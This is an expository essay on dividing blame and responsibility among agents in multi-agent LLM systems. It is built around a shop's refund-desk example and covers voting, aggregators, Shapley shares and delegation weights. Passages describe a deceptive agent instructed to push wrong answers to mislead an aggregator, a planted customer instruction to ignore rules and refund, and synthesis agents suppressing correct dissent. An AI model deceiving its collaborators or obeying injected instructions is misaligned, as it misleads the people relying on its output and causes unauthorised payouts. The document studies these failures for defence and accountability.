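The wording of the question also matters. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) points out that a choice between two answers is the worst case for a vote, because every error is a vote for the same wrong answer. If the readers report the purchase date as 12 March, 12 May and 17 May, no date has a majority, and the shop can send the claim to an employee. If they report only whether the purchase was within 30 days, the same three readings give a 2–1 vote for the refund. Whoever wrote the question and the rule for ties made that outcome possible.

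A majority rule also discards the correct answer when only a minority of agents has it. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) examined three-agent debates across six benchmarks and found that 39.1% of the questions ended in a 2–1 split. The lone agent was right in 25.5% of those splits, so voting discarded a correct answer on about one question in ten. Always following the dissenter would have been much worse, since the dissenter was wrong in the other three-quarters of the splits. The paper proposes a trained classifier that decides when to overturn the majority.

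A selector is an agent that reads the competing answers, and sometimes their reasoning, and picks one. A synthesising aggregator writes a new answer from them, so it can combine good points from several agents, but it can also drop a fact or add a mistake. If the shop's aggregator is allowed to reject the readers' findings, and doing so would have stopped the refund, its acceptance of "12 May" has degree 1 even after a 3–0 vote, while the readers keep their 1/2 each. An aggregator that can overrule the readers on every claim is what social choice theorists, who study collective decisions, call a dictator, meaning a participant whose choice alone fixes the outcome.

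Like a later stage of a pipeline, an aggregator can be blamed for not checking only if it has authority, access and an instruction to check. Discretion alone does not create that duty. An aggregator that receives three dates and no photograph can do little more than count how many agree, even if it runs on a very capable model.

### The duty to check evidence

Asking another model for its opinion is a weak check. When *MOSAIC* sent the unanimous answers from the same test to an aggregator model, accuracy fell slightly, from 82.92% to 82.40%. Yang and colleagues compared majority voting with a general-purpose judge model in four multi-agent systems. Averaged over four benchmarks of mathematics and general knowledge, the judge did slightly worse than voting in three systems and slightly better in the fourth.

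Yang and colleagues got better results by directing the checker to the point where agents disagree. Their system, AgentAuditor, breaks each agent's reasoning into steps and merges the steps that agree, leaving a branch at each disagreement. An auditing model is given the shared reasoning before the branch and the next few steps on each side, and chooses the side with better support. Because ordinary models tend to favour the side that more agents took, the researchers trained the auditor on examples where an answer's popularity did not indicate whether it was right.

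The important cases are those where most agents are wrong but at least one is right, because majority voting always fails on them. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, AgentAuditor recovered the right answer in 65.35% of these cases. When the majority was right, it kept the correct answer 97.28% of the time and introduced an error in the other 2.72%. Across the four systems and four benchmarks, AgentAuditor beat voting by roughly 3.2 percentage points on average.

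All the models in these tests were small, and with the strongest one the gain on GSM8K was less than one point because voting already scored above 92%. The method also cannot catch a mistake that every agent makes, since it examines only the points where they disagree. At the refund desk, such an auditor would look at the crease in the receipt if the readers disagreed about the month. If all three read "May", it would have no disagreement to examine, so the shop would need a different check, such as comparing the receipt with its sales records.

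An aggregator that cannot see the evidence is easy to mislead. In *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You*, Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic (2025) tested a design called mixture of agents, in which layers of agents refine each other's answers before an aggregator writes the final one. They used two layers of three agents on 500 hard multiple-choice questions about long passages. For each question, the six agents had the passage and the right answer, and they argued for that answer. The aggregator saw only their arguments.

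In the most vulnerable set-up, Wolf and colleagues split the passage so that each agent in a layer had a different excerpt. The aggregator model scored 37.9% with no help and 92.8% with six honest agents. When the researchers told one agent in the second layer to ignore the other agents' arguments, promote a wrong answer and argue against the right one, accuracy fell to 44.3%. A deceptive agent did less damage when every agent had the whole passage and it also took the others' arguments into account. In that set-up, with a mid-sized Llama model as aggregator, accuracy fell from 97.4% to 87.8%.

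The deceptive agent caused these errors, but the aggregator had no passage to check the disputed point against. If a shop built its desk this way, the designer would be at fault for the missing check. Missing information explains only part of the losses. Accuracy rose by 15 to 45 percentage points, depending on the aggregator and the kind of deception, when Wolf and colleagues removed the deceptive agent's contribution, even though this also removed that agent's excerpt.

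The most effective defence in that experiment was to sort the agents' arguments into two groups by similarity and delete the smaller group, which brought accuracy back up to 82%. Accuracy reached only 55% when the aggregator was shown the groups and left to decide. But Wolf and colleagues had arranged for the outlier to be the liar. In *Minority Sentinel*, deleting the minority is how a vote loses the correct dissenter. An operator can't know in advance whether the agent that disagrees is broken or is the only one that looked properly, so anyone using such a filter should at least record what it removes.

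### The duties to report dissent and keep sources attached

A written synthesis can hide disagreement that a vote tally would show. Huang and colleagues ran discussions in which a moderator combined the agents' arguments over several rounds. The outcome moved towards the majority and away from a minority of experts, even when the moderator had initially disagreed with the majority.

Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, examined 14,400 runs of systems in which agents play medical specialists and agree on an answer. The runs covered six system designs and six sets of questions, some of them about medical images. An auditing model read the exchanges and flagged ten kinds of failure. In 5.11% of cases, an agent had the right answer, but the synthesis or decision step kept the majority's wrong one. In 28.76%, the system relied on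 an agent's role instead of evidence.

In one case, involving a pelvic scan, two specialist agents held to the same answer, but the synthesising agent chose a different one because it came from the agent labelled "Radiology". An agent with that label may run on the same model as the others, so the label alone is weak evidence of expertise. The shop would gain nothing by naming one of its three identical readers "senior receipt specialist", and its results might get worse if the aggregator gave that reader's answers more weight because of the title.

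In another case, three specialists chose the same option but relied on incompatible rules for staging a cancer. The synthesising agent described the conflict as a difference in terminology. Zhu and colleagues found neglected contradictions of this kind in 5.48% of cases. A vote count of 3–0 would not have revealed the conflict, so reports of dissent have to include disagreements about reasons.

These rates are probably somewhat high, because medical experts rejected 48 of a sample of 200 failures that the auditing model had flagged. The 5.11% is a share of all cases, including the many with no correct minority, so it does not measure how often a lone correct specialist is overruled. The rate of suppressed minorities rose from under 4% at the first synthesis or decision to between 17% and 19% in later rounds, perhaps partly because disputed cases are more likely to reach a later round.

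Zhu and colleagues want a unanimous recommendation to come with the vote count, the dissenting arguments, any changes between rounds and a way to trace it back to the evidence. Tracing matters because repetition can make a claim seem more credible. In one of their cases, an agent described a pathology image wrongly but still picked the right answer. Later agents built on the false description, and the group unanimously chose a wrong answer. An aggregator that received only the discussion would have found plenty of support for the mistake.

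In the coat example, a careful aggregator would write "12 May according to two readers, 12 March according to one" and attach the photograph. This would pass much of the responsibility to the policy agent, as would a note about the crease on the intake form. If the aggregator could have reported the split but wrote only "12 May", it would have kept most of that responsibility.

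## Turning responsibility into numerical shares

A shop that wants the suppliers of its AI agents to repay a $240 loss needs shares that add up to $240, but degrees of responsibility seldom add up to 100%. The shop can calculate the shares after the failure, based on what each agent did. It can also set them in advance, based on how much authority it gives each agent, but those shares do not depend on which agent made the mistake.

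### Dividing one loss after the failure

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published the standard method in 1953 as a way to divide what a group gains by cooperating. To apply it to a failure, an investigator first chooses a baseline for each agent, which is what the agent would otherwise have done. At the refund desk, the obvious baseline is that the agent does its job properly. The investigator starts with every agent at its baseline and switches them, one at a time, to what they actually did, until one agent's switch turns the outcome from good to bad. An agent's Shapley share is the fraction of all possible orders in which its switch turns the outcome bad.

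In symbols, suppose there are *n* agents. Let *v*(*S*) be 1 if the shop pays the wrong refund when only the agents in group *S* act as they really did, and 0 if it doesn't. Agent *i*'s share is

Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ],

where |*S*| is the number of agents in *S* and the sum runs over every group that leaves out *i*. The last bracket is the difference *i* makes by joining the group. The fraction before it is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*. If chance affects the outcome, *v*(*S*) is the probability of a wrong refund.

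On the coat claim, the intake agent misread the date and the policy agent skipped the comparison with the receipt. If the intake agent switches first, the form has the wrong month, but the policy agent still compares the dates and refuses the claim. The refund goes out only once the policy agent switches too. If the policy agent switches first, it skips the check, but it refuses the claim because the form correctly shows that the customer bought the coat 69 days ago. The refund then goes out only once the intake agent switches too. Each agent's switch triggers the refund in one of the two orders, so each has a share of 1/2, or $120. The payment agent did its job properly, so switching it changes nothing and its share is zero, even though the but-for test counts it as a cause.

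This result depends on how the investigator describes the policy agent's act. If the act is "skipped the check", a correct form still leads to a refusal. If it is "approved the claim", the money goes out whatever is on the form, so the policy agent tips the outcome in both orders and its share is 1. "Skipped the check" is the fairer description, since the agent approved the claim only because of the date on the form.

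Now suppose that three readers all write "May" and a fixed majority rule decides the date. The date becomes wrong once two readers have switched to their real answers, so the second reader to switch changes the outcome in every order. Each reader is second in a third of the orders, so each has a share of 1/3, or $80.

The shares change if the aggregator could also have caught the error. Suppose it had the photograph, an instruction to compare it with the readings and the authority to reject them, but passed on "12 May" without looking. The wrong refund now requires both the aggregator's lapse and at least two misreadings. The aggregator tips the outcome when at least two readers come before it. This happens when it is third or fourth, which is half of all orders, so its share is 1/2, or $120. The three readers divide the other half equally, at 1/6 or $40 each. Adding more readers would not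 reduce the aggregator's share. With five wrong readers and a majority of three, the aggregator still has 1/2 and each reader has 1/10.

The method's main appeal is that it is the only rule that meets four plausible requirements. The shares must add up to the whole amount, an agent that makes no difference must get nothing, and agents that play the same part must get equal shares. If a failure causes two separate losses, an agent's share of the total must also equal the sum of its shares of each loss.

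The requirement of equal shares is the most open to dispute. Writing the wrong month and failing to notice it count equally in the calculation because the refund would not have happened without both. Someone might reasonably think that making a mistake is worse than missing one, or that the policy agent was more at fault because it ignored an explicit instruction. The formula accounts for neither, so the investigator would have to adjust the result afterwards.

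The method was designed to divide gains. In *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025) use it only for that, proposing Shapley shares as training signals for agents after a successful run. An agent's share can be negative if the team would have scored better without it. For failed runs, they look for the first error and reward later attempts to repair it. One likely reason is that they score a failure as zero, which leaves nothing to divide. The refund desk avoids this by dividing the loss instead of the score. Yang and colleagues present a theory and leave experiments for later.

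### Estimating shares by running the agents again

In the coat example, it is easy to say what would have happened if one agent had acted differently, but with real agents someone has to find out. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes an open-source tool that does this by rerunning part of the work. The tool assigns shares of responsibility to steps, such as a decision or a tool call, and one agent may be responsible for several steps.

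The tool records the model's exact input before each step, including its instructions, its tools and the earlier messages. To test a step, it has the same model generate a new action from the same starting point and lets the run continue. It repeats this many times and counts how often the run ends badly. The user has to supply a rule for scoring the outcome.

In Shah's example, a customer's message contains a planted instruction to ignore the rules and pay a full refund. The support agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, calls the refund tool and writes a polite confirmation. The tool call moves the money, but it follows mechanically from the decision, which the replay report identifies as the cause.

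Rerunning a step also reruns every later step, so a harmless early step can appear to matter because the real mistake, made later, sometimes doesn't recur. Shah therefore looks for the last step at which a new attempt still clearly changes how often the run fails, since the failure is settled after that point.

This works for a single decisive step but not for two steps that cause a failure only together. If the tool reruns one and leaves the other wrong, each looks fully responsible, and their effects add up to about 2. If the tool reruns both and they are usually correct, each looks almost irrelevant. The tool therefore also estimates Shapley shares by keeping the recorded actions for some steps, rerunning the others, and using the proportion of bad endings as *v*(*S*).

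Shah tested this on an artificial three-step process that failed only if two particular steps both went wrong. The estimated shares were 0.44, 0.45 and roughly 0, and they added up to 0.909, compared with an exact total of 0.91. The total is below 1 because a rerun can fail too. A total of 0.91 corresponds to a 30% chance of failure at each of the two steps, so both fail again in 9% of reruns. In another artificial process, the single-step method correctly found the one decisive step. These tests show that the calculations work when the cause is known, but not how accurate the tool is on failures of real agents.

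The number of runs needed for an exact calculation doubles with each added step. Ten steps can form 1,024 groups, so 20 reruns per group would take 20,480 runs. The tool instead samples random orders of the steps, pairs each order with its reverse, and stops at a budget the user sets. A smaller budget makes the shares less certain, and the tool reports a confidence interval for each share. Shah gives no running times or prices. The method also requires tools that do nothing irreversible, so the shop would have to connect its agents to a dummy payment system before replaying a refund.

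More important for fairness is the baseline. The tool does not compare a step with the correct action. It compares it with what the same model would do on another attempt. Suppose the intake agent would misread the creased receipt in 90% of attempts, while the policy agent would skip its check in only 10%. Suppose also that the shop records the check as a separate step from the approval. The shares of the two steps are then:

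- intake: 1/2 × (1 − 0.9) × (1 + 0.1) = 0.055
- policy check: 1/2 × (1 − 0.1) × (1 + 0.9) = 0.855

The agent that nearly always gets creased receipts wrong has a share of 5.5%, because trying again would rarely have helped. The policy agent, which is usually right, has a share of 85.5% for one error. These shares are useful to an engineer who wants to know what was unusual about the run. They would be a strange basis for billing the two suppliers, since the one with the worse product would pay less.

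### Cheaper ways to calculate shares

Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, point out that reruns take a lot of computation and are also unstable, because changing one message can change everything the later agents write. They calculate shares from a single recorded run instead. A language model starts from the final answer and traces each statement back to the earlier statements that support it. The agents whose statements were needed for the answer share the credit.

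In one example, agent B supplies the key evidence and agent E uses it to write the answer. Agent C rewrites B's evidence, but E doesn't need the rewritten version. The calculation leaves out C's rewrite, so B and E each get half of the credit and C gets none.

On medical questions answered by three agents, the method used 85.7% fewer model calls than working through every group of agents. The two methods ranked the agents similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.814 (1 would mean identical rankings). Jiang and colleagues also found agents that contributed little to the answer but could do a lot of damage if they failed, which matters for blame. The misread date at the refund desk would be easy to trace because it appears on the form and in the approval, but the method could easily miss the policy agent's half of the fault because a skipped check leaves no statement to trace.

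Another shortcut is to remove one agent at a time. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) does this in SHARP, a method for training a planner that hands subtasks to worker agents. SHARP scores the finished run as 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if not. It then masks one worker's contribution, scores the result again, and gives the worker the difference as credit. The planner gets a scaled average of its workers' credits, with any negative credit counted as zero. The paper starts from the Shapley formula but uses this simpler comparison because the full calculation would be impractical.

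Even with the simpler comparison, calculating credit for every worker raised the training time for each batch from about 684 to 1,345 seconds. Accuracy on a test of questions that need several steps of research rose from 47.00% to 50.76%, and the trained agents used somewhat less text to reach an answer. The test had only 200 questions, so the gain is equivalent to seven or eight more right answers.

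Removing agents one at a time to divide blame has the same flaw as the but-for test. If three readers are all wrong, removing any one of them doesn't change the outcome, so none gets any blame. If two faults were both necessary, each gets full blame, and the shares add up to 2 instead of 1. An approximate signal can still be good enough for training.

The flaw also complicates one of the paper's findings. In the trained system, 12.96% of the worker calls had positive credit and 4.40% had negative credit. The other 83% or so made no difference when removed, and the paper suggests that many of them could be redundant. Some may be, but a worker that confirms another's correct finding also has zero credit, even though its work would matter if the other worker got it wrong.

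A share is also only as sensible as the score behind it. One question in the paper is which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781. A worker reported, correctly, that Thomas Jefferson was governor and that formal parties did not yet exist. Without the worker, the planner answered "Democratic-Republican". The paper presents this worker as harmful, although its report was more historically accurate than the planner's answer.

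The simplest approach is to divide the blame equally among everyone at fault. *Of Errors and Echoes* (Diao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this in ECHO, a method for training a single agent that makes a series of tool calls. In the paper's example, a customer wants item A, but the agent selects item B and checks its stock. The agent then learns of the mismatch and carries on anyway. ECHO assigns half of the blame to the original selection and half to the failure to correct it. It assigns none to the stock check, because at that point the agent had no way to know the item was wrong.

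Most of the work in ECHO therefore goes into deciding who was at fault. A judging model looks at what the agent could see when it acted, without the rest of the run, so that hindsight doesn't affect its verdict. Diao and colleagues choose equal shares because one recorded failure cannot show how much each error mattered. If two errors occur and the run fails, perhaps both were necessary, or perhaps either would have been enough. Correcting one would have prevented the failure in the first case but not in the second. (The Shapley shares happen to be 1/2 each in both cases, so the uncertainty would not matter here.)

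ECHO also leaves part or all of the blame unassigned when the records are poor. It assigns all of the blame if the records are complete, half if there may be other sources of the error, and none if the evidence conflicts. If the shop cannot establish whether anyone else altered the coat form, the intake and policy agents would each get 1/4 of the blame, or $60, and $120 would remain unassigned.

On simulated customer service tasks, an agent trained with ECHO scored 2.77 percentage points higher than one penalised only for its first error, and 9.51 points higher than one that learned only from the final result. These results support combining careful fault-finding with shared blame as a training signal, but they don't show that equal shares are fair.

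Applying the three calculations to the refund desk shows where they differ. In this table, the baseline is always an agent that does its job properly.

| Failure | Shapley share | Correcting one agent at a time | Equal split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread date and skipped check | 1/2 each | 1 each | 1/2 each |
| Three wrong readers, fixed majority rule | 1/3 each | 0 each | 1/3 each |
| Three wrong readers and a careless aggregator | readers 1/6 each, aggregator 1/2 | readers 0, aggregator 1 | 1/4 each |

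The equal split matches the Shapley share unless one agent has more influence than the others. In that case, it assigns the aggregator the same share as each reader, even though the aggregator alone could have prevented the refund and no single reader could. For a small loss, an equal split among the agents at fault is probably good enough, and it is much easier to explain to a supplier.

### Weights fixed by delegation

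A company may want to settle the shares before anything goes wrong, such as in a contract. *Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)* (Sun, 2026) derives these shares from delegation degrees, which are numbers from 0 to 1 that measure how much decision authority one agent passes to another. At 0, the receiving agent only makes recommendations, and at 1 it acts without review.

Suppose the customer service manager delegates refund claims to an orchestrating agent with a degree of 0.8. The orchestrator delegates to the policy agent with a degree of 0.5, and the policy agent delegates to a date-checking agent with a degree of 0.9. Each agent's weight is the authority it receives minus the authority it passes on:

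| | Receives | Passes on | Keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Orchestrator | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Policy agent | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Date-checking agent | 0.36 | 0 | 0.36 |

Sun's formula gives the same weights for the three agents. If the degrees are α₁, α₂ and so on, the weight of agent *j* is

α₁ × α₂ × … × α*ⱼ* × (1 − α*ⱼ*₊₁),

and the last agent's weight is the product of all the degrees. The formula has no entry for the manager. Sun nevertheless claims, in Lemma 3.6, that the agents' weights always add up to 1. In this example they add up to 0.8.

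The mistake is easy to find by writing out the sum for three agents:

(α₁ − α₁α₂) + (α₁α₂ − α₁α₂α₃) + α₁α₂α₃ = α₁.

Everything cancels except the first degree, α₁, but Sun's proof has 1 in its place. The lemma is therefore true only when the original delegator passes on all of its authority. The missing 0.2 is the part the manager kept, and adding a weight of 1 − α₁ for the delegator corrects the total. Out of $240, the manager would then account for $48, the orchestrator for $96, the policy agent for $9.60 and the date-checking agent for $86.40.

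Sun also proves an upper limit on any one agent's weight. In this example the limit is 0.999, which barely restricts the weight. No agent downstream can have more than the 0.8 that the manager passed on, so the first degree is a simpler and tighter limit. Sun's limit holds, but one step in the proof is wrong. It implies that the orchestrator's weight is at most 0.09, when it is 0.40.

Version 1 of the paper contains no experiments. Sun plans tests with hospital, stock market and school data, and a check of the upper limit using 10,000 random chains of agents. That check should find no violations, but it would not reveal the error in Lemma 3.6 because it never adds up the weights.

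Even with the correction, it's unclear what a degree of 0.8 means for a refund. Sun describes partial delegation as blending the agent's action with a standard one. An investment fund can do that by moving its portfolio most of the way towards an agent's suggestion, but a shop either accepts a claim or refuses it. The shop could let the agent decide 80% of claims alone, but then each claim has a degree of 0 or 1.

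The weights also don't depend on what the agents actually did. If the date-checking agent did perfect work and the policy agent disregarded its report, the date-checking agent still has a weight of 0.36 and the policy agent 0.04. Such weights can make sense for dividing an insurance premium, since nobody knows yet which agent will make the next mistake. They make much less sense for assigning responsibility after a particular mistake, which is how Sun proposes to use them in an audit.

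The most serious difficulty is that a manager could escape responsibility by supervising less. If the first delegation degree is 1, the manager's weight is zero, and if all the degrees are 1, the last agent in the chain has a weight of 1. By contrast, Bovens's option of holding the person at the top to account keeps the manager answerable however much work the agents do. Delegation degrees may describe who made the decisions, but a scheme that also has to give managers a reason to supervise needs a minimum share that they can't delegate.

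### A table with several kinds of responsibility

A single number can hide the fact that a company was legally at fault but followed normal professional practice, or the reverse. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, propose keeping these judgments separate in a "responsibility tensor". This is a three-dimensional table with an entry between 0 and 1 for each combination of party, harm and kind of responsibility. The kinds of responsibility include law, regulation, ethics and technical standards. The parties are people and companies, each responsible for the software they built, deployed or maintain.

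To calculate a party's share, the investigator multiplies its score for each kind of responsibility by that kind's weight and adds the results. Suppose the shop and its software vendor agree to consider only law, weighted 0.6, and technical standards, weighted 0.4. An investigator scores the vendor at 0.3 on law and 0.7 on standards, and the shop at 0.5 and 0.2. The vendor's share is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.46. The shop's share is 0.38, and 0.16 is left over. If the two weights are swapped, the vendor's share rises to 0.54 and the shop's falls to 0.32, even though the facts are the same.

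Hu and colleagues would let whoever governs a field, such as medicine or finance, set the weights, and want the parties to record them before deployment. They leave open how to choose the weights, but suggest adjusting them as evidence of harm accumulates. They accept that people with different values will disagree about the weights, and think it better to argue openly than to leave the choice inside a formula nobody has examined. That is a good reason to publish the weights, but if the weights are open to argument, the parties with the most influence over the rules can influence their own shares.

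Under the scheme's second method, a party's share must be proportional to its causal contribution, and must be zero if the party could not reasonably have foreseen the harm. Causal contribution is the probability of the harm as things happened, minus its probability if the investigator neutralises that party's decisions. The standard for foreseeability is what a reasonably informed party in that role should have expected.

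The two calculations can conflict. The coat refund would not have happened without both the vendor's misreading and the shop's skipped check, so their causal contributions are equal. If both the vendor and the shop could foresee the harm, their shares should be equal too, but the weighted entries gave 0.46 and 0.38. The paper has no rule for filling in the table so that the two calculations agree.

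Changing one party at a time also brings back the problem with votes. If three vendors each supply one wrong reader, every vendor has a causal contribution of zero, but if one vendor supplied all three, its contribution would be 1. Hu and colleagues assign whatever is left over to institutions, such as the bodies that set standards or certify products, if they had the power to close the gap and did not. With three vendors, the whole loss would fall on those institutions. Using Shapley shares to measure causal contribution would fix this by giving each of the three vendors 1/3.

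Hu and colleagues apply the table to an agent that browses websites. They assign part of the responsibility for a badly chosen search to the developer of the search skill, and part of the responsibility for leaving the permitted site to the platform's operator. They give no numbers for these shares. Their experiments concern software that predicts from an agent's early steps whether the run will fail, so the results provide no evidence about how well the shares work.

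### What a share depends on

Changing the baseline can greatly change the shares for the same wrong refund. The table below compares three baselines for the coat claim, using the failure rates of 90% and 10% from the replay example. It assumes that the payment agent always pays an approved claim.

| What the agent would otherwise have done | Intake | Policy | Payment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
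| Its job, properly | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 |
| Another attempt by the same model | 0.055 | 0.855 | 0 | 0.91 |
| Nothing, because it was absent | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 |

Removing any one of the three agents would prevent the refund, so the payment agent gets a third of the blame even though it only did what it was told. Comparing outcomes with and without an agent is a reasonable way to decide whether the agent is worth its cost. For blame, it seems best to compare the agent with one that does its duty, but this only works if somebody wrote the duty down.

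Mu and Najib's baseline is instead the best that the other agents could have done to prevent the harm. In their example, two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction and neither brakes, so a crash is certain. If only the first car had braked, it would still have failed to stop, and crashed, with a probability of 0.2. If only the second had braked, the probability of a crash would have been 0.6. If both had braked, the probability that both failed to stop and crashed would have been 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12.

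The first car's share is therefore 1/2 × (0.6 − 0.12) + 1/2 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.64. The second car's share is 1/2 × (0.2 − 0.12) + 1/2 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.24. The first car has the larger share because its brakes were more likely to work. That seems right for two drivers on the same icy road, since the first had a much better chance of preventing the crash. It seems less right if the second car's owner had neglected its tyres, because the calculation takes the poor grip as given. The owner's neglect would have to be counted separately.

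Each agent's share depends on who is counted. If a human reviewer also had the receipt and missed the wrong date, the refund needed three failures, and the intake agent's share falls from 1/2 to 1/3. With nine careless checkers, it falls to 1/10, even though the intake agent made the same mistake each time. A vendor with a poor receipt reader would therefore benefit if its customers added more checks, even useless ones.

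Splitting an agent in two has a similar effect. Suppose the company that supplies the policy agent replaces it with two agents, one to fetch the receipt and one to compare the dates, and the refund required both of them to fail. There are now three equal shares, and the company's total rises from 1/2 to 2/3 although its product did no worse. For the same reason, an agent's shares for its individual steps don't generally add up to the share it would have as a single agent. To bill companies, the investigator should treat each company as one participant from the start.

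The developer who designed the desk may belong in the calculation too. If three copies of one model misread the receipt and another model would have read it correctly, the developer's choice of model enters the formula in the same way as the careless aggregator. Counting the developer gives the developer 1/2 of the responsibility and each reader 1/6. Leaving the developer out gives each reader 1/3, and the shop might wrongly conclude that it should improve the readers rather than use a different model.

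Whether the shares must add up to 1 depends on what they are for. An engineer looking for a repair may prefer numbers that don't. Correcting one agent at a time gives the misread date and the skipped check a value of 1 each, because fixing either would have stopped the refund. A company dividing a bill needs a fixed total, so someone has to pay any remainder.

In the example with the two cars, the shares add up to 0.88, because the crash had a probability of 0.12 even if both cars did their best. Mu and Najib leave that 0.12 unassigned. An insurer that had to divide the whole loss could scale up the shares to about 0.73 and 0.27, or split the 0.12 equally to get 0.70 and 0.30. The cars' behaviour gives no reason to prefer either method, so the parties would do better to agree on one before a crash.

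When the baseline is another attempt by the same models, the two agents at the refund desk account for $218.40 of the $240. The other $21.60 reflects the 9% chance that the same desk would have made the same mistake again. This remainder may be easier to assign, most obviously to whoever chose the models and put them to work.

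## What happens when several agents share a decision

Sharing a decision can make it unclear who is responsible for the result, and it can also make each agent less careful. Both problems are called "diffusion of responsibility", but a system can have either one without the other. The first depends only on what each agent had the power to do, so logicians can prove theorems about it. Only experiments can show whether sharing a decision makes agents less careful, because that depends on how they behave.

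### What counts as being able to prevent an outcome

In *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) call an agent responsible for an outcome if, at some point, it could have guaranteed a different outcome whatever the other agents did. A decision procedure allows diffusion of responsibility if it can end with two or more agents responsible. The opposite problem is a responsibility gap, an outcome for which no single agent is responsible. In *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) study such gaps using the same definition of responsibility.

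The word "guaranteed" makes Naumov and Tao's definition stricter than the but-for test, which assumes that the other agents respond as they normally would. The intake agent caused the coat refund under the but-for test, but it is not responsible under their definition, because the policy agent could have approved the refund even if the form had shown the right date. The policy agent is responsible, because it could have refused the refund whatever the form said.

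Under this definition, agents who vote at the same time are not responsible either. When three readers vote two to one for May, each wrong reader has a degree of responsibility of 1 on Chockler and Halpern's measure. Under this definition neither is responsible, because neither could have guaranteed "March" when the result also depended on the other two votes. Naumov and Tao describe a dean who can decide a question alone or pass it to a committee of three, which votes by paper ballot. No committee member is ever individually responsible, but the dean is responsible for every outcome, including the committee's, because the dean could have decided the other way at the start.

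An investigator works backwards from the possible endings to find which outcomes each agent could have guaranteed. On its own turn, an agent can guarantee an outcome if at least one of its options leads to a position where it can still guarantee that outcome. On another agent's turn, it can do so only if all of that agent's options lead to such a position.

### Two agents and a veto

Suppose the shop has two agents decide each claim. The policy agent either refuses the claim, which ends the matter, or approves it. A fraud agent then releases or blocks the approved refund. (Some American colonies made laws in the same way: an assembly passed a bill and the English king could veto it.)

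| Policy agent | Fraud agent | Result | Who could have guaranteed the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| approves | releases | refund | both |
| approves | blocks | no refund | fraud agent |
| refuses | does not act | no refund | neither |

If the shop pays a bad refund, either agent could have stopped it, so responsibility is diffused between them. If the fraud agent blocks a good claim, it alone is responsible, because the policy agent's approval could not secure the refund on its own. If the policy agent refuses a good claim, there is a responsibility gap, because the fraud agent might have blocked the refund anyway.

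The gap is hard to accept, since the policy agent is the one that refused. Naumov and Tao mention a different kind of responsibility, called "seeing to it", which applies to an agent whose act made the outcome certain. The policy agent has that kind. A shop that used only the stricter definition would have no agent to hold responsible for most of its wrongful refusals.

The shop can remove the diffusion of responsibility either by abolishing the fraud agent's veto or by letting the fraud agent decide every claim and treating the policy agent's finding as advice. Both changes leave one agent to decide alone, which Naumov and Tao prove is the only way for two agents who take turns to avoid diffusion.

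The veto shows why. The policy agent can settle the result by refusing, or it can leave a real choice to the fraud agent. Whenever an early agent has both options, there is some result that both agents could have prevented. This can be avoided only if early moves settle who will decide and never the result itself. With two agents, the procedure then becomes a contest to be the decider, and game theory shows that one of them has a strategy that always wins a finite contest of this kind. That agent can get whatever result it likes from the start, which makes it a dictator in Naumov and Tao's terms.

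In larger groups, the decider can change from case to case. Suppose an orchestrating agent sends each refund claim to either a clothing agent or an electronics agent, and the chosen agent decides alone. No agent controls the result from the start, because the orchestrator can't force a refund and neither specialist can be sure of receiving the claim. Once a specialist has the claim, however, it alone is responsible for the decision. Naumov and Tao call this an elected dictatorship and prove that every turn-taking procedure without diffusion has this form.

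The converse is false. In their model of the American constitution, Congress can block or pass a bill alone, because it can reject the bill or override the president's veto. But if the president vetoes a bill and Congress fails to override, both are responsible for the bill's failure, because each could have made it law. So giving one agent the last word doesn't prevent shared responsibility unless the others are also unable to settle the result.

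When the decision is yes or no and every agent knows all the earlier moves, a procedure has no responsibility gap if and only if it is an elected dictatorship, even if some agents act simultaneously. It follows that if a turn-taking procedure for a yes-or-no decision avoids diffusion, exactly one agent is responsible for each outcome. Because its voters don't take turns, a secret majority vote can avoid diffusion without a dictator, which it does by leaving no voter responsible for anything.

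### The order of decisions and the mistake that matters

In *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) study procedures in which each agent acts once, in a fixed order. They hold an agent responsible only for breaking a stated rule, which makes it easier to avoid both responsibility gaps and diffusion at once.

In one example, Ann, Bob and Charles enter a salsa competition that requires a woman and a man in costumes of the same colour. Each has a red, a white and a blue costume. If they choose independently and turn up in three different colours, none of them could have guaranteed a match, so there is a responsibility gap: no one is responsible for the failure. If Ann chooses first and the others see her choice, Bob and Charles can each match her, so both are responsible for a failure. If Ann chooses last, only she can guarantee a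 match, so she alone is responsible for a failure and there is no gap.

A poor choice of order can create new problems. Suppose the three receipt readers vote openly, one after another, and the majority wrongly chooses May. Who is responsible depends on the sequence of right and wrong votes. If the votes are May, May and then anything, no reader could have guaranteed March, so there is a gap. If they are May, March, May, only the third reader could have, so that reader alone is responsible. If they are March, May, May, the second and third readers each could have, so there is diffusion.

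Changing the order in which agents act doesn't help when two parties must both agree. In many American states, a prisoner on death row receives clemency only if both a board and the governor support it. If the first to act refuses, neither could have guaranteed clemency. Having agents take turns can't remove existing diffusion of responsibility either, because an agent that could prevent the outcome when everyone acted at once can still prevent it.

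The verdict on the refund desk's veto changes if the shop counts only one kind of mistake. The veto causes diffusion but no gap if the shop cares only about wrongful refunds, and a gap but no diffusion if it cares only about wrongful refusals. The shop therefore has to say which mistake it cares about before it can judge the design.

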